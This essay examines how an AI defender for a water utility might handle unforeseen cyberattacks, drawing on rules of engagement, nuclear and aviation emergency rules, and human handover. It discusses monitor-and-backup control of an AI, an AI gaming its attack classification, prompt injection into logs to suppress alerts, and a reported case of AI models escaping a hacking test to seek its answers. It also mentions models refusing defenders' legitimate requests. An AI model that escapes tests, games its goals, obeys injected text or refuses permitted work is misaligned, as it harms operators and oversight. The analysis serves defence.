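The programme may also certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one system. The AI could then write any response for the main controller, provided the monitor switches to the backup in time. Suppose the pressure limit is 8 bar, the pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar per second, and the backup needs 5 seconds to stop the rise. The monitor must then switch at 7.5 bar or earlier. A proof of this covers every response the AI might write, since it depends only on how fast the pressure can rise. But the proof no longer holds if an intruder can falsify the pressure reading or disable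 the monitor.

Ammann expects AI to make proofs much less work to produce. In an earlier American research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of proving has usually grown too fast with the size of the system. If AI removes that obstacle, the remaining mistakes will mostly be in the models and safety requirements, and people will have to examine those especially carefully.

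### Guarantees, delays and assumptions

| Method | What it guarantees | Delay during an attack | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | The program follows the safety policy | 1–3 milliseconds to check a proof in the tests by Necula and Lee, plus the time to find it | The policy and the checker are correct |
| eBPF verifier | The program uses memory safely and finishes | One check before the program runs, plus any rewriting after a rejection | The verifier has no relevant errors |
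| Verified parts | The sequence is safe and ends with the stated result | Very little for the check, but a safe order may involve waiting | Nothing outside the model interferes |
| Agreement between predictions | A limit on how often the system acts when its choice is hallucinated | Time to write and compare candidates, plus feedback after each abstention | New cases resemble the calibration cases |
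| Trial in a digital twin | No general guarantee, only the result of that trial | As long as the trial takes | The twin reproduces the important effects |
| Certified monitor and backup, as proposed in Safeguarded AI | The whole system stays within its limits, whatever the AI composes | None before the response starts | The readings are true and the backup works |

A general response can give the AI time to use the slower methods. If isolating the office network cuts off the intruder within a second, and the storage tank can supply the town for six hours, the AI has most of those six hours to find a proof or try its response in a digital twin. There may be only seconds when the pressure in a main is already close to bursting it, so the utility must decide beforehand whether an unproven response may run.

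## How do military rules of engagement provide for the unforeseen?

Armed forces also have to decide in advance what people may do in unforeseen situations. They do this mainly through rules of engagement, which are orders about when, where and against whom a commander may use force. The rules limit a commander's authority but usually leave the choice of technique open. If they don't fit the situation, the commander can ask for more authority. If there is an attack, the commander can act in self-defence without asking.

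Rules of engagement must stay within the law of war but are often stricter. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army handbook for military lawyers, gives political reasons for this. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to keep a conflict from escalating. Commanders can also learn from the rules what the government wants, in case they cannot contact anyone to ask. An automated defender is in the same position if an intruder cuts it off from the people in charge.

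### Permissions without instructions

The US standing rules are partly secret, so the most complete public example is the menu of model rules in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which any country can adapt. Like the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, the handbook is a drafting guide, and its rules are not binding until a government adopts them.

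Cole and colleagues state that rules of engagement do not assign missions or give tactical instructions. Their main example is an imaginary operation at sea to enforce United Nations sanctions against a country called Alpha. Three of the operation's eight rules allow its members to defend themselves, their units and the people on ships they have boarded. A fourth allows force, including deadly force, to accomplish the mission. The other four cover warning shots, shots to disable a ship, orders to change course, and boarding a ship that does not cooperate. A captain still has to decide how to approach a ship, where to aim and whom to send aboard.

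The eight rules are a closed list of permissions, but they allow far more than eight responses because the captain devises the response within them. The model rules for computer networks likewise grant permissions without specifying which computer commands to use. One permits attacks on networks, with blanks for who must authorise them, what effect they may have (such as disrupting or destroying) and which systems they may target. Another permits "active computer network defence" against unauthorised activity in friendly systems, again with a blank for who must authorise it.

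The water utility could write a rule like "the AI may interrupt the network traffic of any office computer for up to an hour" and let the AI write the commands. This would give the AI more freedom than a list of five primitives, but the rule would be harder to enforce. A name filter like the one in *SOCpilot* would not be enough, because the utility would have to work out what a command will do before it runs, as a computer does when it checks proof-carrying code against a safety policy.

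### When the rules are silent

A commander will eventually want to use a weapon or tactic that the rules don't mention. Whether this is allowed depends on whether the rules are permissive or restrictive.

The US standing rules of engagement date from June 2005 and were still current in 2020. The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy in response to a freedom-of-information request. The rules are permissive, meaning that a commander may use any available lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs approval from a higher authority or a specific measure restricts it.

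The same document contains a second set of standing rules, mainly for helping civilian authorities within the United States and for guarding military bases. These rules are restrictive, so any weapon or tactic they do not approve needs the consent of the Secretary of Defense. Cole and colleagues also chose the restrictive form. If their rules do not address a measure, commanders must assume they have no authority to use it, except in self-defence.

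Lawyers can read every permission before an operation begins if the rules are restrictive, but only the restrictions if the rules are permissive. Permissive rules therefore allow a dangerous tactic that nobody thought of, as long as it is lawful. Military commanders have training and the law of war to guide them in such cases, while an AI has only what its designers gave it. If the utility told its AI to do anything it liked except send commands to the pumps, the AI might isolate the computer that controls the chlorine dosing, which would obey the rule but could put too much chlorine in the water.

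Like the US armed forces, the utility can use both forms. It could give the AI permissive rules for office laptops, which are easy to replace, and restrictive rules for any computer that affects the water.

### Tightening and loosening the rules

A commander may tighten the rules for subordinates but may not allow them to exceed what higher authority has approved. If A₁ is the set of measures that the government permits, A₂ the set that the force commander permits and A₃ the set that a ship's captain permits, then

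A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃.

Anyone who has checked the government's list therefore knows the most that any ship may do, apart from self-defence, without seeing the orders issued lower down the chain of command.

US commanders adjust the standing rules with "supplemental measures". According to the Army's *Rules of Engagement*, the measures reserved for the President, the Secretary of Defense and the most senior commanders generally permit something otherwise restricted, while those available to lower commanders can only add restrictions. A lower commander who tightens rules that the Secretary approved must report it. This is sensible, because otherwise each level could add its own restriction until the people at the bottom had no workable response, without anyone at the top knowing.

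A commander who needs more authority has to request it. In the procedure that Cole and colleagues describe, the commander has to explain why the new rule is necessary and what will happen without it. In their example, a neighbouring country, Bravo, sends warships to harass the force and lets smugglers use its territorial waters. The force's commander requests two more rules, one allowing the force to use force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission and one allowing it to enter Bravo's waters to stop the smuggling. Headquarters grants the first but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing a diplomatic solution. The commander at sea may not have known about this, which is a good reason for headquarters to make the decision.

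If no rule on the list is suitable, the commander can write a new one in plain language and give it an unused number. The section on computer networks has four rules, lettered A to D, which leaves 22 letters free for additions. The captain is therefore limited to the rules on the list unless the people who can approve additions extend it.

Every message repeats the full text of the rules in force, so commanders need to keep only the latest message. In the example, headquarters states in the opening paragraph of its reply that it has authorised rule 20 C, which was already in force, although the commander asked for 20 D. The full text of 20 D follows, so the error does no harm, but software that read only the number in the first paragraph would have missed the new permission.

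The message formats set no deadline for a reply. In the US system, the request goes from a combatant commander, who typically commands all US forces in a large region, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense. An intruder in a computer network could finish long before an answer arrived, so the request would mainly help against the next attack.

Cole and colleagues also provide a quicker arrangement, in which headquarters approves a rule in advance but only a named commander may activate it. In the operation against Alpha, this applies to disabling shots and to boarding uncooperative ships. The captain asks for permission by the quickest suitable means, and formal confirmation follows. The utility could treat "disconnect the pump controller" this way. Its engineers would check the action beforehand, and during an attack the duty engineer would decide only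 whether to use it, though waiting for even one person would still delay the response.

### Self-defence

Under the US standing rules of engagement, a unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit, without waiting for permission, against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of an imminent one). "Imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate", and people at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent.

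Self-defence suits unforeseen cases because it does not depend on how the attack works. The commander may use "all necessary means available", subject to two conditions:

- **Necessity** means that there is a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The authority to use force lasts only as long as the act or the intent does.
- **Proportionality** means that the force is enough to respond decisively, but that its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what is required. It may be more intense than the attack.

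Cole and colleagues' model is stricter about when force may begin, allowing it only if peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough. Under the US rules, forces should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but according to the Army's chapter they do not have to. The two texts could therefore lead to different decisions about the same approaching boat, even though both require necessity and proportionality.

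The right of self-defence can also be limited. US unit commanders may limit how individual members of their unit defend themselves, and Cole and colleagues report that some countries allow higher authority to limit even a unit's right to defend itself. In contrast, a textbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, also called *Rules of Engagement*, states that the rules never limit self-defence.

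Self-defence covers only some of the situations that the rules do not foresee. The smuggling in Bravo's waters was not an attack on the force, so the commander had to ask for permission to act and accept the refusal. If the utility gave its AI a similar right to protect the water supply, the AI could respond freely to the false pump commands but not to an intruder who was only copying customers' addresses.

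According to the Army's chapter, the line between self-defence and accomplishing a mission is not always clear. This could be a serious problem for an AI that has more freedom in self-defence than at other times. An AI trained to stop intruders might learn to classify almost anything as an attack on the water supply, because doing so would give it more ways to succeed. The utility would need to check these classifications at least as carefully as the AI's responses.

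### Why a short list can still be dangerous

Air defence shows how much can depend on classification. When an unidentified aircraft is in range, the crew's most important decision is whether to fire or hold fire. That list has only two options, and engineers could test the weapon thoroughly.

The difficulty is knowing what the aircraft is. Before using force against an object in the air, US forces have to consider that:

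- it may be hard to identify, by eye or electronically
- it may be a civilian aircraft
- a defector may be flying it
- it may be in distress, or the crew may not know where they are
- it may be a drone
- hijackers may have taken it over, or nobody may be in control.

Firing would be a terrible mistake in several of these cases, even if the weapon worked perfectly. Shortening the list of options would help only if it removed the option to fire, which would leave the crew defenceless against a real attack. The utility has the same problem with "isolate a computer". Its engineers may have proved what this simple action does, but the AI can still apply it to the wrong machine.

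Crews can reduce the risk by gathering more information. US forces intercept unidentified aircraft for a closer look when they can, and pilots take care not to frighten the people on board. Cole and colleagues recommend measures that both warn and test the other ship, such as calling it by radio or changing course to see whether it follows. They add that starting with mild measures gains time, which may make deadly force unnecessary.

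### Could software judge necessity and proportionality?

Parts of the standard look suitable for software. Cole and colleagues base a finding of hostile intent on capability and intention, and list signs such as aiming a weapon or coming within firing range. A program could watch for these signs without getting tired or frightened. It could also start with the mildest response and stop as soon as the attack ended.

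Proportionality can be roughly calculated. Suppose the utility's AI has three possible responses to an intruder in the office. (All the figures are invented.) The expected total cost of each response is its own cost, plus the chance that it fails multiplied by the damage the attack would then do.

| Response | Chance of stopping the attack | Cost of the response | Expected total cost if the attack would do $1 million of damage | Expected total cost if it would do $10 million |
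|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one computer | 60% | $500 | $400,500 | $4,000,500 |
| Isolate the office building | 95% | $20,000 | $70,000 | $520,000 |
| Disconnect the entire network | 99% | $200,000 | $210,000 | $300,000 |

Isolating the building is best for the smaller attack, and disconnecting everything is best for the larger one. The two options are equally good when the damage would be $4.5 million. A program can do this arithmetic instantly, whereas a tired operator might disconnect everything to be safe.

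But the answer depends on how much damage the intruder will do if not stopped, and therefore on the intruder's intention. The US rules for operations at sea and in the air state that "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent." Cole and colleagues likewise reject any conclusive checklist. If the attack were new, the AI would have no similar cases to help it estimate the damage or the chance that each response would work. An intruder who knew about the $4.5 million threshold could also make a minor intrusion look worse so that the AI would disconnect the network.

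The same sign can also mean different things. Cole and colleagues list pointing a radar or a laser designator at a ship as a sign of hostile intent. But they also suggest pointing a fire-control radar, which guides weapons, at another ship as one way to find out what it intends. Two crews following the same handbook could each mistake the other's test for a threat. Automated defenders could make the same mistake much faster. If one scans an unfamiliar computer to identify it, that computer's defender may mistake the scan for an intruder's search for weaknesses and respond in kind.

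People also make mistakes in these uncertain judgements, so a fair comparison is between the AI and the person who would otherwise decide, given the time and information each would really have. The AI might well do better at choosing which of 100 office computers to isolate first. Letting it decide whether half the town should lose its water to protect the other half is harder to justify. No measurement settles how to weigh one kind of harm against another, so somebody has to choose the weights and answer for them.

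Cole and colleagues' model checklist for attacks in an armed conflict has 11 steps. One is to check whether the target is on a list of prohibited targets, which software can easily do. Another is to decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A program could answer that too, but only by applying a judgement somebody had already made, possibly with a very different attack in mind.

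US policy requires autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*. A person does not necessarily have to approve every shot, but those who authorise or operate such a system must follow the applicable rules of engagement, so the responsibility stays with them.

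The US rules for space operations do not limit a commander's authority to protect a satellite by passive means, such as moving it, turning it or switching it off. When force is necessary, the commander should prefer local, temporary and reversible effects. The utility could similarly give its AI standing permission to take reversible steps on the utility's own office computers, including steps that nobody had listed, and require a person's approval for everything else.

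The AI would still have to judge correctly which actions are reversible. Switching off a satellite for an hour may lose only an hour's work, but if the AI switches off the water pumps for that long, a hospital may run out of water before it switches them on again.

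## What happens when no listed response fits and a person must decide?

An AI defender with a fixed list of responses can hand an attack over to a person when none of them will work. The person may do something that isn't on the list, so the utility can handle some attacks that the list doesn't cover without letting the AI write its own commands. But the AI has to detect that no listed response will work, the plant has to stay safe while the person decides, and the person has to find a response in time.

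Suppose an intruder is sending false commands to the utility's pumps. The handover could go like this:

1. The AI compares its five actions with the situation and finds none that would lower the pressure.
2. It enters a holding state, which engineers have checked beforehand. Here it uses a separately wired switch to stop the pumps, and the storage tank supplies the town for up to six hours.
3. It calls the duty engineer and reports what it has observed, which responses it has ruled out and when the tank will be empty.
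4. The engineer decides what to do. The AI carries out the order if it can, or records what the staff do by hand.

The holding state is a listed response, but it only has to be acceptable for six hours, which makes it much easier to design than a complete answer to an unknown attack. Engineers can later use the record from the last step to examine what worked and perhaps add it to the list.

When no listed response fits, an engineer who invents one is composing freely, as an AI without a fixed list would, and nobody has checked the result beforehand. If there is time, the utility should run the engineer's commands through the same checks it would apply to an AI's.

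An intruder may also block the call or fake one. US nuclear plants have a similar problem with warnings of an approaching aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations requires operating plants to have procedures for verifying that these warnings are authentic and for staying in continuous contact with their source. The utility could similarly use a telephone line that doesn't depend on the office network, and have the engineer call back before ordering anything drastic.

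### Noticing that nothing fits

The AI may never refer the decision to a person, because a new attack can look like a familiar one. Suppose malware inside a pump controller issues commands under an engineer's name. The AI classifies this as a stolen password and resets the engineer's credentials. The commands continue because the malware never needed the password, but the AI does not alert anyone because a listed response seemed to fit.

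Many programs that classify incidents make this mistake easily because they have to choose from a fixed list of categories. A common method gives each category a score, takes the exponential of each score and converts the results into percentages of their total. If four known types of attack score 2, 0, −1 and −1, the first gets 81%. This percentage shows only that the first type fits better than the other three, so the program can appear confident even when all four fit badly.

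Adding a category for "none of these" helps somewhat, but its designers have to train it on attacks they already know about. They also have to decide how unfamiliar an incident must look before the AI calls someone. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incidents are outside the list's coverage. (These figures are invented.)

| Setting | Uncovered incidents that lead to a call | Uncovered incidents missed | Needless calls |
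|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 80% of uncovered and 10% of ordinary incidents | 16 | 4 | 98 |
| Strict: flags 40% of uncovered and 1% of ordinary incidents | 8 | 12 | About 10 |

With the sensitive setting, only one in seven of the AI's calls to staff is necessary, so the staff may stop taking them seriously. With the strict setting, nearly half are necessary, but the AI doesn't call staff about most of the attacks it can't handle.

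Noticing that a response has failed is often easier than predicting that it will. Before resetting the password, the AI could record that the false commands should stop within 30 seconds. If they don't, it enters the holding state and calls the engineer, however well the attack seemed to match. This would catch the malware in the pump controller, but not an attack that does all its damage in those 30 seconds or one that also falsifies the readings the AI uses to judge success.

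An attacker can also try to persuade the AI not to call the engineer. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that attackers injected malicious instructions into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. If the utility's AI reads logs, an intruder might add a sentence to them that describes the incident as routine maintenance. An alarm that calls the engineer whenever the pressure exceeds a limit would be immune to this because it reads no text.

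### Procedures for functions instead of causes

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem of mistaken recognition. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misread an accident and cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. Emergency procedures at the time were mostly organised by event, so the crew had to work out what had happened before they could choose a procedure, and a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong one.

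After the accident, US plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms and vital functions. The crew still tries to find the cause, but it also checks a short list of functions at regular intervals and restores any that are failing. The procedures for Westinghouse reactors list six functions, including keeping the chain reaction stopped, cooling the core and keeping enough water in the system. An operator who sees that the core is getting too hot can start cooling it without knowing whether a valve, a pipe or a colleague's mistake caused the problem.

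Even the federal rules on insurance take this approach. They list the kinds of action that may be necessary to make a reactor safe and stable after an accident, whatever its cause: shutting the reactor down, establishing long-term cooling, keeping the chain reaction from restarting, controlling radioactive releases, and securing structures and equipment to limit exposure.

The water utility could organise part of its own list this way, with entries such as "keep the pressure within limits", "keep the chlorine within limits" and "keep water flowing to the hospital". For excessive pressure, the procedure might be to reduce the pump speed from the control room, then at the pump itself if that fails, and finally to open a bypass valve. The same procedure would work whether the cause was forged commands, a broken sensor or an employee's typing error. In Ashby's table, each of these responses would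 have an acceptable outcome in many rows, including rows nobody had thought of.

Such a list can still have gaps, because the people writing it may overlook a function. A utility that listed only pressure and chlorine would have no procedure for stolen customer data. Functions can also conflict, for example if lowering the pressure cuts off the hospital on the hill. Westinghouse crews check their six functions in a fixed order of priority, and the utility would need to rank its functions too. Restoring a function also doesn't remove the intruder, who may disrupt it again.

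### Equipment for accidents beyond the design

Operators cannot carry out a procedure for cooling a reactor without a working pump. In March 2011, a tsunami much higher than the designers had planned for disabled most of the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for such extreme events. They were to rely first on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally on equipment brought in from elsewhere. The industry set up two national depots for this last stage.

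A portable pump can supply cooling water after an earthquake, a flood or an act of sabotage, so nobody has to predict which will happen. It also lets the crew do something they physically couldn't do otherwise, which matters more than permission to improvise.

For the water utility, the equivalents would be valves that staff can turn by hand, a mobile pump, portable chlorine tests and printed maps of the mains. An intruder can't reach any of these over the network. But a crew may need an hour to drive to a valve and connect a pump, so the equipment is useful only if the holding state lasts at least that long.

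### Permission to depart from the rules

Some industries with very detailed rules also specify who may break them in an emergency. US nuclear plant operators must follow their licence conditions and technical specifications, which limit, for example, how long a safety system may be out of service. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that in July 1982 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted 5–0 to publish a proposed exception. The NRC presented it as a clarification of the existing rules.

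The exception is now in section 50.54(x) of the nuclear rules. A plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence conditions or technical specifications if:

- there is an emergency
- the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety
- no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

Under section 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it. Once a plant has shut down for good, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead. The NRC later issued a notice, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, to clarify this requirement, which had apparently caused some confusion.

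To meet the last of the three conditions, the operator only has to find that no adequate permitted action is immediately apparent. The operator doesn't have to prove that every permitted action would fail, which could take hours. An AI could use a similar standard for calling the engineer. If it has searched its list for ten seconds without finding an adequate response, it should call, even though a longer search might find one.

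*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, section 91.3 of the federal aviation rules, lets a pilot in command deviate from any of the general flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as necessary. The pilot doesn't need anyone's approval, though the FAA may ask for a written report afterwards. *In-flight emergency* gives pilots of small drones the same authority, so a person still decides even when nobody is on board.

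Another section, *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, explicitly allows a pilot to depart from an air traffic clearance to follow an advisory from the collision avoidance system. The Tupolev crew's manual at Überlingen ranked the controller above the system. A clear rule about which instruction takes priority can therefore matter as much as permission to improvise.

Reactor operators need approval and pilots don't, probably because a control room normally has a senior operator in it, while a pilot may have seconds to act and nobody to ask. The utility could use both arrangements. A technician alone at a pumping station could be allowed to close a valve and report it later, while a change to the chlorine dosing would need the duty engineer's approval first.

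A newer set of nuclear rules, for plants that may be much more automated, divides authority between people and machines. Under its *Facility licensee requirements*, a plant may vary its output with demand if an operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system can immediately refuse a demand that would challenge safe operation. A qualified person must still approve any emergency departure from the licence beforehand. The same division would suit the utility's AI, which could refuse dangerous requests itself but would need a person's approval to act outside its rules.

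These clauses remove a legal obstacle to improvised action and identify who is responsible for it, but they do not make it safe. They rely on that person knowing the plant or aircraft well, which is why they specify licensed operators and pilots.

### Out of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder for operators to keep the expertise they need for such decisions. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases. But people lose skills they rarely use. An operator who only watches a reliable machine also struggles to stay attentive, and may know little about its recent behaviour when something goes wrong.

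Suppose the utility has 1,000 incidents a year and five engineers, who used to handle 200 each. The AI now handles 980 incidents and refers 20 to the engineers. Each engineer therefore handles four a year, all of which were too difficult for the AI. If the AI improves and refers only five, each engineer handles one a year.

Bainbridge concluded that highly successful automation may need the greatest investment in training people. Simulators can provide some of the practice, but they can't include an attack nobody foresaw. The engineers can still practise tasks common to most emergencies, such as running the pumps by hand. The utility might also let them handle some ordinary incidents themselves, although they would probably be slower than the AI.

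Even a simple handover from automation to a person can take several seconds. In a simulator experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car when there was no immediate danger. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took about 26 seconds. These drivers were returning to a task they knew well. An engineer who has to understand an unfamiliar attack will need far longer.

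### How long does an intruder need?

Companies that sell security products publish most of the figures on intruders' speed, and they benefit if customers conclude that people are too slow. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time criminals take to get from the first computer they break into to another one. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65% increase in speed from the year before, which implies that the earlier average was about 48 minutes.

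An analyst who needs 20 minutes to investigate a case and starts at once would finish nine minutes before an average intruder moves on. In 2024 the margin would have been 28 minutes. The fastest intruder would have moved on before most people had finished reading the alarm, so no analyst could have finished in time.

Google Cloud (2026) goes further and claims that the 22-second hand-over between criminal groups makes "human-speed triage" obsolete. That speed is a good reason to isolate a computer automatically, but not to leave people out of every later decision. Other intruders are slow, and Mandiant attributes the longer time intruders now go undetected mainly to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Once someone has noticed such an intruder, waiting twenty minutes for an analyst to decide would make little difference.

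### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the system consisted of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for the test's answers. The intrusion lasted about four days, with two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity.

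Hugging Face gave its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A language model was already sorting its security data to separate real signals from noise, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face contained it before OpenAI got in touch. Its staff fixed the flaw the intruder had used to get in, removed the intruder from the affected systems and rebuilt them. They also replaced the stolen credentials, along with others as a precaution, and tightened the rules on what may run on their systems.

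Hugging Face described the attack as different from anything it had handled before, because an AI had run it from start to finish, but the response consisted largely of familiar measures. Two of them, rebuilding a machine and replacing credentials, correspond to actions on the water utility's list of five, so a short list would have covered much of the response. The utility's list has no equivalent for closing the flaw, which kept the intruder from returning the same way and required someone to understand the company's own software.

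AI also helped the staff understand what had happened. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. Hugging Face estimates that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Even a few hours is much longer than CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, so the general measures can't wait for a complete analysis.

Two details of the account should worry anyone who relies on calling a person. The intruder spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the call may have been slower before. The commercial AI models the analysts tried first also refused to examine the attack, because their safety filters could not distinguish the defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines,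 which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. The water utility has a further reason to do so. If its AI responds to an attack by cutting the internet connection, the duty engineer can no longer reach a model that runs elsewhere.

### Flooding the analysts with calls

An attacker who knows that the AI calls for help can trigger so many calls that nobody gets to the important one. Suppose the utility shares a team of three security analysts with neighbouring towns. Each analyst needs 20 minutes a case, so together they clear nine an hour. If 12 cases arrive an hour, the backlog grows by three an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 24 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait 24 / 9 hours, or 2 hours and 40 minutes.

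The delays begin well before the team reaches its limit, because cases don't arrive at regular intervals and some take longer than others. With the usual assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and exponentially distributed handling times that average 20 minutes), the average waits are:

| Cases an hour | Average wait before an analyst starts |
|---|---|
| 6 | 9 minutes |
| 8 | 48 minutes |
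| 8.5 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 9 or more | Grows without limit |

If the team normally gets six cases an hour, an attacker who adds two more an hour, which might not look like an attack, raises the average wait from 9 minutes to 48. A 48-minute wait is longer than the average criminal needs to reach a second computer.

A safe holding state gives analysts more time to decide, but computers stay offline while their cases wait. If the AI isolates one computer for each open case and 12 cases arrive an hour, 27 computers are offline after eight hours. Analysts are working on three of them, and the other 24 are waiting. The attacker has taken just over a quarter of a 100-computer network out of service by raising false alarms.

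Reversible interim actions lessen this problem. The AI might block only a computer's outgoing traffic, or isolate the computer for an hour and then reconnect it automatically. But with a wait of 2 hours and 40 minutes, a one-hour isolation ends before anyone has looked at the case, and a real intruder can carry on. Without an expiry time, the action stays in place until someone is free to reverse it.

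With **priority rules**, analysts deal first with the cases that could do the most harm. A case involving the pumps should come before one involving an office laptop. But an attacker can try to make false cases look urgent. Nine of these an hour would keep all three analysts constantly busy, and they would never get to a real intrusion that looked minor.

The team could reserve one analyst for cases picked at random from the less urgent ones. If 60 of these are waiting and the analyst reviews three an hour, each case has a 5% chance of being reviewed in that hour. This offers little protection against a single intrusion, but an attacker who needs several intrusions to stay hidden runs a greater risk that at least one will be reviewed.

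The AI could also combine similar alarms into one case, so that a person spends 20 minutes on 30 copies of the same trick instead of ten hours. An attacker might then vary the false alarms, or make the real intrusion resemble them so that the AI groups them together. The second tactic brings back the original difficulty, because the AI again has to recognise that something unfamiliar is different.

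Calls about the water supply should therefore not enter the shared queue. If they did, an attacker who triggered 30 cases an hour would make the backlog grow by 21 an hour. After about two and a half hours, a new case would wait six hours, and the storage tank would run dry before an analyst opened it. A separate line to the duty engineer avoids this, provided only a few events, such as excessive pressure, can trigger it. The utility still has to decide in advance whether the AI should restart pumps that an intruder may still control or let the taps run dry if the engineer doesn't answer and the tank is nearly empty.
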